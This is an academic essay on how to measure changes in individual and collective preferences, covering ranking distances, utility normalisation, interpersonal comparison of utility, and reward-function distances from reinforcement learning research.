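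Position weights can also make the size of a change depend on its direction. Rast multiplies each option's change of place by a weight based on its position in one person's ranking. For the rankings a, b, c, d and b, c, a, d, his measure gives 11 in one direction and 13 in the other. He accepts this because he wants to model how distant other people's values look from one person's point of view. But if the measure were used for change over time, a town that changed its mind and then changed it back would have made two changes of different sizes. Choice-based distances avoid this problem because the probability that two rankings lead to different choices doesn't depend on which came first.

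### Discounting swaps of similar options

Farnoud and Milenkovic also propose distances for cases where some options are nearly the same. They start from the Cayley distance, which is the smallest number of swaps needed to turn one ranking into another when any two options can be swapped, not only neighbours. They then give swaps between similar options a lower weight and look for the sequence with the smallest total weight.

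For tax rates, the size of a reversal might be the gap between the two rates in percentage points. A change in someone's ranking from 20%, 21%, 60% to 21%, 20%, 60% then has size 1, while a change to 20%, 60%, 21% has size 39.

Without the costs, the Cayley distance gives odd results as a measure of preference change. With four options, exchanging the first and the last reverses five of the six pairs but counts as one exchange, while moving the last option to the top reverses only three pairs but takes three exchanges. A sensible measure therefore depends mainly on the costs, and ten options need 45 of them, one for each pair. Residents could supply the costs by saying how far apart they find the options, but that would be close to reporting utilities.

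The option weights in the distances of Nishimura and Ok and of Aveni and colleagues can't replace these costs. When a person's choice from a set changes, the size of the change depends on the sum of the old and new picks' weights, not on how alike the picks are. For a switch between two nearly identical parks to count for almost nothing, both parks would need weights close to zero, but then a switch from either park to the library would count for too little.

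### The measure depends on the expected feasible sets

In the earlier example with a park, a library and a pool, 100 residents swapped their top two options in the first decade, and 150 swapped their bottom two in the second. Which decade had the larger change depends on the feasible sets:

| Feasible set | First decade | Second decade |
|---|---|---|
| Always a pair, all pairs equally likely | 33.3 | 50 |
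| All four sets equally likely | 50 | 37.5 |
| Always all three options | 100 | 0 |

Each entry is the average number of residents who would choose differently. If pairs are equally likely, the two decades show equal change when all three options are available one time in seven. The first decade shows the larger change if all three are available more often than that, and the second does if they are available less often. An analyst who doesn't know whether the frequency is 10% or 20% therefore can't say which decade saw more change.

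Baldiga and Green find the same problem when they measure polarisation. In each of two societies, half the people rank four options in the order a, b, c, d. The other half is split evenly between b, a, d, c and d, a, c, b in the first society, and between c, a, b, d and d, b, a, c in the second. The first society is more polarised than the second if people only choose between pairs, less polarised if all sets of options are equally likely, and equally polarised if all four options are always available. So making large sets more likely doesn't move the comparison steadily in one direction.

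But this dependence can also be useful, because a realistic distribution can solve the problem of split options. If the survey again lists two parks instead of one, and all 11 sets of the four options are equally likely, the totals go from 50 and 37.5 to 54.5 and 13.6, so splitting the park still changes them a lot. But the town may know that it will have land for either both parks or neither. The four equally likely sets then contain both parks wherever they used to contain one, and the totals return to 50 and 37.5. The swap distance can't take this into account, because it is always calculated from pairs.

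Realistic distributions of choice problems are harder to obtain than equal ones. *Assent-maximizing social choice* (Baldiga and Green, 2013) uses the frequency of different choice problems as data, which would replace the analyst's guess with a record of what was available. But such a record covers only the choices that somebody decided people would face.

### When an option disappears

This creates a more serious problem for using the distance to measure influence. Suppose 1,000 residents all rank a park first, a library second and a pool third, and the town builds the majority's favourite among the available options. Later, 600 of the residents move the library above the park. All three options are available with probability q. Otherwise, the owner of the only suitable site refuses to sell it for a park, which leaves the library and the pool.

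The 600 residents choose differently only if the park is available, so the size of the change in preferences is 600 × q. The town's decision also changes only in that case, from the park to the library, so the change in the outcome, measured as the probability of a different decision, is q.

sensitivity = q ÷ (600 × q) = 1/600

The probability q cancels out of the measured sensitivity, so if q falls from 1 to 0.01, the sensitivity stays the same even though residents lose nearly all their chance of getting a park. As q approaches zero, so does the measured size of the change in their view of the park, and at q = 0 the sensitivity is 0/0. With the swap distance, the denominator is 600 reversed pairs whatever the value of q, so the sensitivity falls from 1/600 to 1/60,000 when q falls from 1 to 0.01.

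Baldiga and Green think that disagreement about an option known to be infeasible should not affect the distance. This is sensible for their purpose, since two people who disagree only about something neither can have have little reason for conflict. But a measure of influence has to allow for the possibility that someone made the option infeasible, because removing options is a way to take influence away from people.

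One could defend the constant 1/600 on the grounds that the town still follows its residents whenever they have a choice, and that the loss of options needs a separate measure. This is consistent, but then a steady sensitivity is no evidence that the residents have kept their influence.

A better reply is to fix the distribution over feasible sets in advance and use it for every period, as a price index can keep the same basket of goods while shops change what they sell. If the analyst fixes the distribution while the park is certain to be available, the change in preferences has size 600 in both cases, and the sensitivity falls by a factor of 100. The analyst can also calculate the sensitivity with the current distribution. The fixed-distribution sensitivity divided by the current one is q, so comparing the two separates the loss of options from any change in how the town responds to the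 options that remain.

I think this reply answers the objection as stated, but it has two problems. The result depends on the starting date, because if the park's owner refused to sell before then, the distribution already excludes the park. And if a tram becomes possible later, it has probability zero in the fixed distribution, so changes in people's views of it have size zero even when they lead the town to build one. The analyst could include every option that anyone might come to want and make all sets of options equally likely, but that brings back the question of whether to list one park or two.

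Fixing the distribution also changes what the number measures. It becomes the probability that people's choice would change if they had the options the analyst thinks they should have, rather than the options they actually have. Which options they should have is a judgement about what people are entitled to decide, and data on past feasible sets can't settle it.

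## Measuring distances between utilities

Change Y, from (10, 9, 0) to (10, 1, 0), doesn't change the person's ranking, so its size is 0 under the swap distance and the choice-based distances. But it can change what the person wants the town to do when the outcome is uncertain.

Suppose the town can either build b for certain or apply for a grant to build a, and will get c if the application fails. Before Y, the person values b at 9, the same as a 90% chance of a (worth 10) and a 10% chance of c (worth 0), so they want the town to apply only if its chance of success is above 90%. After Y, they want it to apply if the chance is above 10%, so Y reverses their view for any chance between 10% and 90%. Change X, from (10, 9, 0) to (9, 10, 0), matters less here. After X, the person prefers b to a and never wants the town to apply, which differs from their earlier view only if the chance is above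 90%.

Y should count even if the town decides by majority vote and can't respond to it, because a measure of influence should also reflect whether institutions respond to how strongly people feel. If the denominator leaves out changes like Y, a town that ignores them will never look unresponsive.

### Three distances for one person

To compare two utility vectors, take the difference between the old and new utility of each option and drop the minus signs. There are three common ways to combine the differences:

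- The sum-of-differences distance adds them up, as in the earlier count of utility points.
- The Euclidean distance squares them, adds the squares and takes the square root. This is the ordinary straight-line distance.
- The largest-difference distance keeps only the biggest one.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Difference for a, b and c | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 8, 0 |
| Sum of differences | 2 | 8 |
| Euclidean | 1.4 | 8 |
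| Largest difference | 1 | 8 |

The size of a change in utilities can be measured by the sum of the absolute changes, the Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of their squares), or the largest single change. These measures can disagree about which of two changes is larger when one affects many options slightly and the other affects one option a lot. If the utilities of ten options each move by 1 point, the sizes are 10, 3.2 and 1, respectively. If a single option moves by 5 points, the size is 5 on all three. The first change is therefore larger by the sum, and the second is larger by the other two measures.

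When the options are amounts of one thing, such as money, a person's utility is a curve. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) uses two distances between such curves, after putting them on a common scale. The Kolmogorov distance is the largest vertical gap between the curves, and the Kantorovich distance is the area between them. The area has an advantage over the sum of differences because it doesn't depend on how many amounts the analyst lists. Adding a spending level of £150,000 between £100,000 and £200,000 doesn't change the area, but it adds another term to the sum.

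### The same preferences can be any distance apart

The numbers in these calculations depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Their standard justification comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed that if someone's preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions, we can give each option a number so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average number. For example, we can give a person's best option 10 and their worst 0. If the person finds b exactly as good as a gamble with a 90% chance of the best option and a 10% chance of the worst, b gets 9.

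The person's choices don't determine the values 10 and 0. We could instead give the best option 25 and the worst 5, and b would get 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 5 = 23. The vectors (10, 9, 0) and (25, 23, 5) lead to the same choice between any two gambles. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) gives the general theorem that such a utility function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, meaning we can multiply all of a person's utilities by a positive number and add a constant to them, but any other change alters some choice between gambles.

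As a result, the sum of differences between (10, 9, 0) and (25, 23, 5) is 34, although the preferences are identical. Changing the scale can make this sum as large as we like, or bring opposite preferences as close together as we like. For example, (0.010, 0.009, 0) and (0, 0.001, 0.010) represent opposite preferences but are only 0.028 apart. Rescaling can also reverse the order of X and Y. If an analyst writes the utilities after X as (90, 100, 0) instead of the equivalent (9, 10, 0), the size of X rises from 2 to 171, while Y still has size 8.

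### Subtracting the mean and comparing directions

To repair this, we have to remove the shift and the scale before measuring anything. Subtracting the mean from each vector removes the shift:

| | Utilities | Mean | Utilities minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (10, 9, 0) | 6.33 | (3.67, 2.67, −6.33) |
| After X | (9, 10, 0) | 6.33 | (2.67, 3.67, −6.33) |
| After Y | (10, 1, 0) | 3.67 | (6.33, −2.67, −3.67) |

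Multiplying a centred vector by a positive number changes its length but not its direction, so we can remove the scale by comparing only directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. All three centred vectors here happen to have a length of about 7.79, so the product of any two lengths is about 60.67.

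- For X, the products add up to 59.67. The cosine is 59.67 ÷ 60.67 = 0.984, and the angle is about 10 degrees.
- For Y, the products add up to 39.33. The cosine is 0.648, and the angle is about 50 degrees.

Angles range from 0 degrees for identical preferences to 180 degrees for opposite ones. Writing the utilities after X as (90, 100, 0) still gives 10 degrees.

Durand, Kloeckner and colleagues (2015), in *Geometry on the Utility Space*, give a reason to choose the angle over other repairs. They want a distance between preferences to treat the options alike and to have shortest paths that preserve agreement. If one person gradually persuades another, for example, the two should keep agreeing about any pair of gambles they agreed on at the start. Among Riemannian metrics, a class of distances based on the lengths of smooth paths, the angle is the only one that meets both conditions for four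 or more options, apart from a change of unit. The conditions resemble neutrality and betweenness, which lead to the swap distance for rankings.

With three options the theorem fails, and another repair also meets both conditions. It rescales each person's utilities so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1, then measures the distance along the path where one option is always at 0 and another is always at 1. X then goes from (1, 0.9, 0) through (1, 1, 0) to (0.9, 1, 0) and has size 0.2, while Y has size 0.8. The two repairs can disagree about which of two changes is larger. A change from (10, 6, 0) to (10, 4.2, 0) has size 0.18, which is smaller than X's, but its angle is about 12 degrees, which is larger than X's.

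Ha and Haddawy (2013), in *Toward Case-Based Preference Elicitation*, object that any such choice of representative numbers is ad hoc. They avoid this choice by defining distance as the probability that two people would rank a random pair of gambles differently. This extends the swap distance from options to gambles, and we can calculate it for X and Y by hand.

Moving from one random gamble over a, b and c to another either takes probability from one option and gives it to the other two, or takes it from two and gives it to the third. This makes six cases, which are equally likely by symmetry. When b loses probability to a and c, the share that goes to a is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The person likes the move if that share is above 0.9 before Y, or above 0.1 after Y, so their view changes in 80% of these cases. The same is true when a and c lose probability to b. The distance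 between the utilities before and after Y is therefore 2 × 1/6 × 0.8, or about 27%. X changes the person's view 10% of the time in four of the six cases, so the distance for X is 4 × 1/6 × 0.1, or about 7%.

Ha and Haddawy's distance also treats options alike and adds up along agreement-preserving paths, because if two people disagree about a pair of gambles, someone between them sides with exactly one of the two. But it isn't a multiple of the angle, so the angle is unique only if we require a Riemannian metric, and that requirement has more to do with mathematical convenience than with preferences. The drawback of their distance is that someone has to decide how likely each gamble is. Ha and Haddawy treat all gambles as equally likely unless the available ones are known, which brings back the problem of choosing a distribution over feasible sets.

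### Caring twice as much about everything

Removing the scale can hide a change in how much someone cares. If someone's utilities go from (10, 9, 0) to (20, 18, 0), the angle is zero, and so is Ha and Haddawy's distance. But if we read the numbers as strength of feeling, this person now cares twice as much about the whole decision.

One defence is that no change took place. The person would still make the same choice between any two gambles over a, b and c, so the doubling only writes the same preferences differently. This is convincing if utilities have no meaning beyond choices between gambles, but less so if the person has started spending their evenings campaigning about the decision.

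The campaigning suggests that a better answer is to add something outside the decision to the list. Suppose option d is to get c plus £1,000, with a utility of 5 both times. The person's utilities then go from (10, 9, 0, 5) to (20, 18, 0, 5). The angle is now about 15 degrees, because the person cares more about a and b relative to money. An analyst can therefore detect a general rise in concern only relative to a good whose value to the person stays the same. If the person also came to care twice as much about money, the angle would be zero again.

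The angle has two other limits:

- It is undefined for someone who is indifferent among all the options, since subtracting the mean from (5, 5, 5) leaves (0, 0, 0), which has no direction. Durand and colleagues exclude this case. Near it, tiny changes become huge. Someone who goes from (5.1, 5, 5) to (5, 5.1, 5) has barely changed their mind, but the angle is 120 degrees.
- It depends on the list of options. If the survey lists b twice, Y rises from 50 to 59 degrees and X only from 10 to 11.

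Durand and colleagues also warn against comparing two people's centred and rescaled numbers, because the repair only makes changes within one person meaningful.

### Distances between reward functions

Machine-learning researchers developed this kind of repair furthest, between 2020 and 2023. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act by maximising a numerical reward. A reward function assigns a number to each possible step, made up of a state, an action and the state that follows. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Researchers often learn the reward function from people's choices or demonstrations, and want to know how far the learned function is from what people really want.

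Reward functions have the same problem as utilities, with one complication. Suppose a delivery robot gets 5 extra points whenever it enters the kitchen and loses 5 whenever it leaves. Over a route that begins and ends in the hall, the extra points cancel, so the robot has no reason to behave differently. Researchers call such additions potential shaping. In general, shaping adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at each step, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the factor that discounts rewards at each later step. Over an endless route, the discounted additions sum to −Φ(starting state), which the robot can't affect. Shaping therefore doesn't change which behavior is best, just as adding a constant to a utility doesn't.

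*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced EPIC, a distance that removes shaping, shift and scale. To remove shaping, EPIC adds the discounted average reward for leaving the next state to the reward of each step, then subtracts the average reward for leaving the current state and a discounted overall average. The distance runs from 0 to 1 and equals √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two adjusted reward functions over a sample of steps. The correlation between two utility vectors equals the cosine of the angle between them after centring, so this formula would give 0.09 for X and 0.42 for Y.

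EPIC comes with a guarantee about regret, which is the reward a program loses by acting on the wrong reward function. Take the best policy for the wrong function and the best policy for the right one. The regret is at most

16K × (size of the right reward function) ÷ (1 − γ) × EPIC distance

K is small if the sample of steps includes each step about as often as the two policies take it. If the sample leaves out some of the steps they take, the guarantee fails.

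Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage to show how much the choice of sample affects a measured distance. In a simulated maze, Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one remote state, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. When they sampled steps from random movement, which rarely reaches that state, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017, compared with 0.036 for a function learned by ordinary regression. But a program trained on Mirage scored −30.4, against −5.5 for one trained on the regression and −5.2 for one trained on the true reward. With a broader sample, Mirage's distance rose to 0.40. A survey of preferences has the same weakness, because it can't measure a change in preferences about an option it leaves out.

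Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, found a flaw in how EPIC removes shaping. EPIC averages over steps between every pair of states, including impossible ones, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward function has no training data on such steps, so its values for them are unreliable. The researchers' alternative, DARD, uses a model of the environment to average mostly over steps that can happen.

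In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) criticised both EPIC and DARD. They showed that EPIC can be positive for two reward functions that rank all policies identically in every environment. They also found its guarantee too weak, because it compares the loss with the overall size of the rewards rather than with what the program could gain or lose through its choices. DARD came with no guarantee about regret, and impossible steps could still affect it. In the paper's example, the program cycles through three states in a fixed order whatever it does, so no policy is better than any other. DARD still gives a positive distance between two reward functions that differ only on impossible steps.

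STARC, a family of distances between reward functions, ignores differences in scale and potential shaping. It also ignores how reward is divided among an action's possible next states, as long as the average is the same. For example, if an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, a reward of 10 for the first and 0 for the second is treated the same as 5 for each. When a program switches policies because the wrong reward function favours the new one, the worst possible loss, as a share of the range between the best and worst policies, is at least one constant times the STARC distance and at most another constant times it.

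In the running example, someone who acts on the person's old preferences after X would accept a 90% chance of a and a 10% chance of c in place of b. Under the new preferences, this swaps 10 points for 8.1, so the worst loss is 1.9, or 19% of the range from 0 to 10. After Y, someone acting on the old preferences would accept b in place of that gamble and get 1 point instead of 9, a loss of 80%. Measured by regret, the distance is the harm that acting on out-of-date preferences could do.

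Skalse and colleagues say they have provided "essentially a complete answer" to how to measure the distance between reward functions. They prove that any two distances with both guarantees stay within a fixed factor of each other. This is too weak for comparing sensitivities, because if one distance can be anywhere from half to twice another, the two can still give different answers about which decade had the larger change in preferences. They also compared 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments and checked how well each predicted regret. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable STARC distance. Adding up differences instead of squaring them raised the last figure to 0.873, so the choice between the three distances at the start of this section still matters after the repair.

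A second problem with using STARC as the denominator of a measure of influence is that the preferences of a population that has lost all control would seem never to change. Gleave and colleagues point out that if the next state is random whatever the program does, every policy earns the same, so regret is always zero. They conclude that no distance can guarantee a minimum regret in every environment. STARC avoids this by tying the distance to one environment. But if rewards depend only on what happens, and nothing people do affects what happens, any two reward functions are at distance zero. Choice-based distances fail in the same way when options disappear. EPIC also counts steps that are currently impossible, so it is the safer model here despite its weaker guarantee.

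Later work hasn't settled on one distance. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) still starts from EPIC's invariance to scale, shift and shaping. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) proves, for any distance, that a method that estimates an agent's reward after every round can be converted into one that gives a single estimate at the end. The conversion picks one of the estimates at random and doesn't increase the expected error. The agent in this paper is still learning what to do, so its behaviour can change while its reward function stays the same, which complicates inferring preferences from behaviour.

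### How elicitation noise can pass for change

To use any of these distances on people, we first have to measure their utilities. The usual methods are gambles, ratings and trade-offs, and with each, the measured utilities can change even when the person's preferences haven't.

Asking people about gambles follows the theory most closely but demands a lot of them. *Similarity Measures on Preference Structures, Part II* (Ha, Haddawy and Miyamoto, 2013) uses an experiment by Miyamoto and Eraker in which 44 University of Michigan students each answered 42 questions about how long they would live. A typical question asked how many years of life for certain would be as good as a 50% chance of living m more years and a 50% chance of living n more. Each answer gives one equation. If a student finds 8 certain years as good as an even chance of 0 or 20, the utility of 8 years is halfway between the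 utilities of 0 and 20.

These answers also reflect the person's attitude to risk. Someone who becomes more cautious may want the grant application to have a chance of success above 95%, instead of 90%, before accepting it. The utility of b then rises from 9 to 9.5, although the person may like the building no more than before. Whether this counts as a change in preferences depends on whether the town's decisions should respond to it, and they arguably should if the town decides under uncertainty.

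Ratings are easier to collect, and the repair removes some of their noise. If someone uses the middle of a ten-point scale in the second survey and reports (8, 7.4, 2) instead of (10, 9, 0), the angle is zero, because the new numbers are the old ones times 0.6 plus 2. But a survey that accepts only whole numbers would record (8, 7, 2), and the rounding alone produces an angle of about 4 degrees, compared with 10 degrees for X.

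In a trade-off question, a person states how much of one thing they would give up for another, such as how many parking spaces for ten more trees. According to Ha and colleagues, if we know how someone values parking and trees separately, but not the weight of one against the other, infinitely many utility functions fit the data. Answers to trade-off questions provide that weight. An analyst who used gambles in the first survey and trade-offs in the second couldn't tell a change in preferences from a change in method.

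Incomplete answers cause a different error. Ha and colleagues average the distance over all the utility functions that fit each record, so two identical records are at a positive distance if they are incomplete. They consider this desirable for two different people, whose full preferences may well differ. But for one person surveyed twice, it shows a change even if their preferences stayed the same. Suppose we know only that someone ranked a, b, c in that order in both surveys. If the utility of b is equally likely to be anywhere between those of a and c each time, the average probability of ranking two random gambles differently is 11%, which is larger than the 7% for X, a real change.

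It is better to report the change as a range. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method* measures the error in an elicited utility function by the largest distance between any two functions that fit the answers, and the same idea works for change. Suppose that in the first survey someone wants the town to apply for the grant at a 95% chance of success but not at 80%, so b is worth between 8 and 9.5. In the second survey they want it to apply at 95% but not at 60%, so b is worth between 6 and 9.5. The value of b could have changed by anything from 0 to 3.5 points.

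Random errors in the answers inflate these distances, as they do the number of reversed pairs. If a person's preferences stay at (10, 9, 0) but each reported number has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the average sum of differences between two surveys is 3.4 points, more than the 2 points of X. Normalising doesn't prevent this. Skalse and colleagues estimated a STARC distance in a simulation of a robot arm and got about 0.9 for two reward functions that differed only by shaping, whose true distance is 0. They attribute this to adding up absolute values, which makes all noise positive. But they also got 1.7 for two opposite functions, whose true distance is 2. Noise seems to push normalised distances towards the value for unrelated preferences, about 1.4, so it inflates small changes and shrinks large ones.

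Skalse and colleagues say that this isn't a fundamental problem for ranking reward functions, and their ranking came out as expected. But it is a serious problem for sensitivity, which depends on the ratio between two sizes. If the true change is close to 0 in one decade and 2 in another, estimates of 0.9 and 1.7 make the second change look only about twice as large as the first.

An analyst can estimate the noise by surveying the same people twice within a few weeks, when their preferences have presumably not changed much. With squared Euclidean distances, the analyst can then subtract the average distance between the repeated surveys, as long as the errors are independent and equally large in each survey. In the example with errors of 1 point, two surveys of an unchanged person differ by 6 squared points on average, and X adds 2 more. The analyst would find an average of 8 over many people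 like this and subtract 6. However, squared distances violate the triangle inequality, since moving one utility by 2 points counts as 4 in one step but as 1 + 1 = 2 in two equal steps. The analyst can also underestimate the noise if people remember and repeat their earlier answers.

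## Adding up changes across different people

Ana and Ben are two people from the first example. Change Y moves Ana's utilities for a, b and c from (10, 9, 0) to (10, 1, 0). Ben's utilities go from (4, 10, 0) to (8, 10, 0). Ana's preferences move by 8 points and Ben's by 4, so Ana accounts for two thirds of the total. If the survey had given Ben a scale ten times as long, his preferences would have moved by 40 points, and he would account for five sixths of the total.

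The analyst can't tell from Ben's choices which scale is right. The economist William Stanley Jevons, quoted in Levy and Peart's *The Inscrutability of the Mind* (2016), wrote that one mind might be a thousand times as susceptible as another, but that nobody could ever discover the difference if it held in the same ratio in all directions.

### Why the scale can't drop out

Among the distances that work directly on differences in utility, only the one that assigns every change a size of zero gives the same result whichever scale Ben uses.

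The change in a profile can be written as a list of differences, later utility minus earlier utility, with one entry for each person and option. A norm gives each list a length N. Multiplying every entry by a positive number multiplies the length by that number, and the length of the sum of two lists is at most the sum of their lengths. The sum of the absolute differences, the Euclidean length and the largest absolute difference are all norms.

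1. Let D be a change in which only Ben's preferences moved. Every entry for other people is 0.
2. Multiply Ben's utilities by 10, both before and after. The list becomes 10D, and its length is N(10D) = 10 × N(D).
3. Ben's preferences are the same as they were, so a distance that ignores his scale must give N(10D) = N(D).
4. Therefore 10 × N(D) = N(D), which is true only if N(D) = 0.
5. Any change in the profile is a sum of one-person changes. Each has length 0, so the whole change has length 0 too.

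Comparisons of sensitivity need only the ratio between two changes, but when the changes belong to different people, that ratio still depends on how each person's utilities are scaled. For example, multiplying Ben's utilities by 10 multiplies the ratio of his change to Ana's by 10.

The angle from the previous section doesn't depend on Ben's scale. Ana's preferences turn by about 50 degrees and Ben's by about 26. But an analyst who adds these angles assumes that one degree for Ana equals one degree for Ben. This assumption is a common scale, and like any other it needs a justification.

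### Comparing how strongly people feel

Philosophers and economists distinguish two kinds of comparison between people, which *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* defines formally. Comparing levels means judging whether one person is as well off with one option as another person is with the same or a different option. Comparing differences means judging whether the gap between two options is as large for one person as the gap between two options is for another. Measuring a change in collective preferences requires comparing differences, such as whether Ana's 8 points are more than Ben's 4, but not levels, such as whether Ana is better off than Ben.

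Adding up changes across different people is controversial. *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Binmore 2009) opens with a remark by Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, that adding up different people's happiness is like adding 20 apples to 20 pears. In the 1930s the British economist Lionel Robbins argued that neither observation nor introspection lets one person measure another's satisfaction. A commentary on Mises Wire, the Mises Institute's free-market opinion site, points out that his 1938 article on the subject doesn't call such comparisons meaningless, though economists often cite him as if he had. *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark 2024) quotes the article as saying that the assumption of equal capacity for satisfaction rests on "ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration". So Robbins objected to presenting the comparison as a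 scientific finding, and an analyst who presents it as a moral assumption doesn't contradict him.

Someone who refuses to compare the sizes of different people's changes on any basis can still list each person's change. They can also say that preferences changed more in one decade than in another if every person's preferences did. With 1,000 residents that will almost never happen, so they can hardly ever compare two decades.

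The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that there are many intermediate positions between this one and a full common scale. His example was Nero playing the fiddle while Rome burned. We don't need to know exactly how Nero's pleasure compares with the other Romans' suffering to conclude that total welfare fell, because it fell at any plausible exchange rate between the two. In this approach, which Sen called partial comparability, the analyst specifies a range of exchange rates and accepts only the conclusions that hold for all of them.

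Suppose Ana's preferences moved by 8 of her points in the first decade and 3 in the second, while Ben's moved by 2 of his points and then 9. Suppose also that one of Ben's points is worth s of Ana's.

- First decade: 8 + 2s
- Second decade: 3 + 9s

The second decade has the larger change if s is above 5/7, or about 0.71. An analyst who is confident that s is between 1 and 3 can conclude that preferences changed 1.2 to 2.1 times as much in the second decade. An analyst who can say only that s is between 0.5 and 2 cannot tell which change was larger. Reporting the comparison over a range of s seems the most honest approach when nobody knows the exchange rate, although someone still has to defend the ends of the range.

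John Harsanyi, an economist who defended utilitarianism, thought we could find the exchange rate by imagining ourselves in other people's positions, with their tastes as well as their circumstances. In the version that Karni and Weymark describe, an observer has an equal chance of turning out to be anyone.

Suppose the observer, who will be either Ana or Ben, compares two plans for the town. One gives Ana her best option and Ben his worst. The other gives Ana her worst option and Ben one halfway between his worst and best. If the observer finds the plans equally good, the difference between Ana's worst and best options counts half as much as the difference between Ben's. If both people's options are scored from 0 to 10, one of Ben's points then counts as much as two of Ana's.

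Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, asks whose preference for being one person rather than another should count. An observer might prefer being Ana for reasons unrelated to how well her preferences are satisfied, such as admiring her character. If the observer prefers Ana's position because they judge that she is better off, the preference can't support that judgement. Harsanyi relied on general psychological laws to make well-informed observers agree. Hausman replies that we roughly know how people acquire their preferences, but have no evidence for laws that connect a person's preferences and the state of the world to some impersonal measure.

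Measuring change over time adds a difficulty, because the observer has to imagine being in Ben's place at both dates and may come to understand him better in between. Ben's preferences would then seem to have changed when only the observer's understanding of him had.

### Reading the exchange rate from decisions

Harsanyi also proved a theorem that seems to avoid imagination. If each person's preferences between gambles are consistent in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, society's are too, and society prefers whatever everyone prefers, then society ranks options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. Karni and Weymark explain that, on one reading of the theorem, the weights show how the person or body making social choices compares people. If a council is willing to take 1 point from Ana to give Ben 2, it treats one of her points as worth two of his.

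Weights inferred from an institution's decisions can't be used to measure influence, because those decisions are what we want to assess. Suppose a council always follows Ana and ignores Ben. The weights that fit its decisions are 1 for Ana and 0 for Ben. If an analyst uses these weights in the denominator, every change in Ben's preferences will have a size of zero, and the council will look perfectly responsive. The weights have to come from a source other than the institution under study.

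### Giving everyone the same range

The most common answer is to set each person's worst option to 0 and best option to 1, then add up the changes. Ana's change then has size 0.8. Ben's change, from (0.4, 1, 0) to (0.8, 1, 0), has size 0.4. The result is the same if the survey gives Ben a longer scale.

Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, gave this procedure its best-known justification. The economist Kenneth Arrow had required that society's ranking of two options depend only on how individuals rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens argue that this can't hold if strength of preference matters. To know that Ana prefers a to b more strongly than Ben prefers b to a, we have to see how each of them compares a and b with other options. The paper weakens Arrow's conditions, mainly so that society's preferences can respond to the strength of individual preferences. It shows that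 only one rule satisfies the weakened conditions, which is to scale each person's utilities from 0 to 1 and add them.

Karni and Weymark derive the same rule from a fairness condition. They measure strength of preference by probability. Before Y, Ana finds b as good as a gamble with a 90% chance of her best option, so her preference for a over b has a strength of 0.1. Their condition says that if two people disagree about a pair of gambles with equal strength, and everyone else is indifferent, society should be indifferent too. Combined with Harsanyi's assumptions, this gives everyone equal weight. Karni and Weymark acknowledge a drawback: the rule treats people as if they had the same capacity for well-being even if they don't.

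Hausman defends the 0-to-1 rule without appealing to fairness. If well-being is just the satisfaction of preferences, then two people who both have their worst possible outcome are equally badly off, because neither has any preference satisfied. To claim that one is worse off, we would have to bring in something besides preferences. Likewise, two people who both have their best possible outcome are equally well off. Hausman therefore thinks the rule is the only correct comparison for someone who holds this theory of well-being, and he treats its implausible results as a reason to give up the theory. Weintraub, in a critical note on Hausman's article, argues that Hausman fails to show that the rule is the only correct one.

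The defences differ on which options count. Hausman counts everything a person has ever conceived of. If only the options on offer count, someone who barely cares which is chosen still gets the full range from 0 to 1. For example, a resident's utilities of (5.1, 5, 5) for three bus-shelter designs become (1, 0, 0), and that resident then counts as much as one choosing between keeping and losing their home.

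### One dreaded option

A longer list creates the opposite problem. Suppose the survey adds option d, a waste incinerator, which Ana values at −990. Her range grows from 10 to 1,000.

| | a | b | c | d | Size of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three options, before | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | | |
| Three options, after | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | | 0.8 |
| Four options, before | 1 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0 | |
| Four options, after | 1 | 0.991 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.008 |

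Ana feels the same about a, b and c in both surveys, and her view of b changes by the same amount, but the measured size of that change is a hundred times smaller in the four-option survey. Ben doesn't mind the incinerator and values it at 0, so his change still has size 0.4. By this measure, Ana's preferences changed twice as much as Ben's with three options, but Ben's changed 50 times as much as Ana's with four.

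Dhillon and Mertens's argument can be used to defend Ana's four-option numbers. If strength can only mean strength relative to other options, those numbers are correct, since the difference between a, b and c is tiny compared with what she dreads. This is reasonable if the incinerator is a serious possibility, but much less so if Ana only thought of it because the survey asked. Hausman accepts that his version of the rule rates people who are good at imagining bliss as worse off, and he counts this against the preference theory. Similarly, when the rule is used to measure change, a person with a vivid imagination barely seems to change their mind about anything real.

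The problem gets worse if the option appears between two surveys. Suppose Ana's utilities for a, b and c stay at (10, 9, 0), but the first survey lists three options and the second lists four. Her normalised numbers for a, b and c go from (1, 0.9, 0) to (1, 0.999, 0.99), a total movement of 1.089. Ana hasn't changed her mind, but her measured change is larger than in Y, where she did. As with reversed pairs, the analyst has to use the same list for both dates.

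No other normalisation avoids the problem entirely. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post about methods like these, every normalisation that respects unanimous preferences either depends on irrelevant options or makes one person a dictator. The post adds that none is immune to lying, so people who know how the analyst will use their answers can increase their weight in the total by misreporting them.

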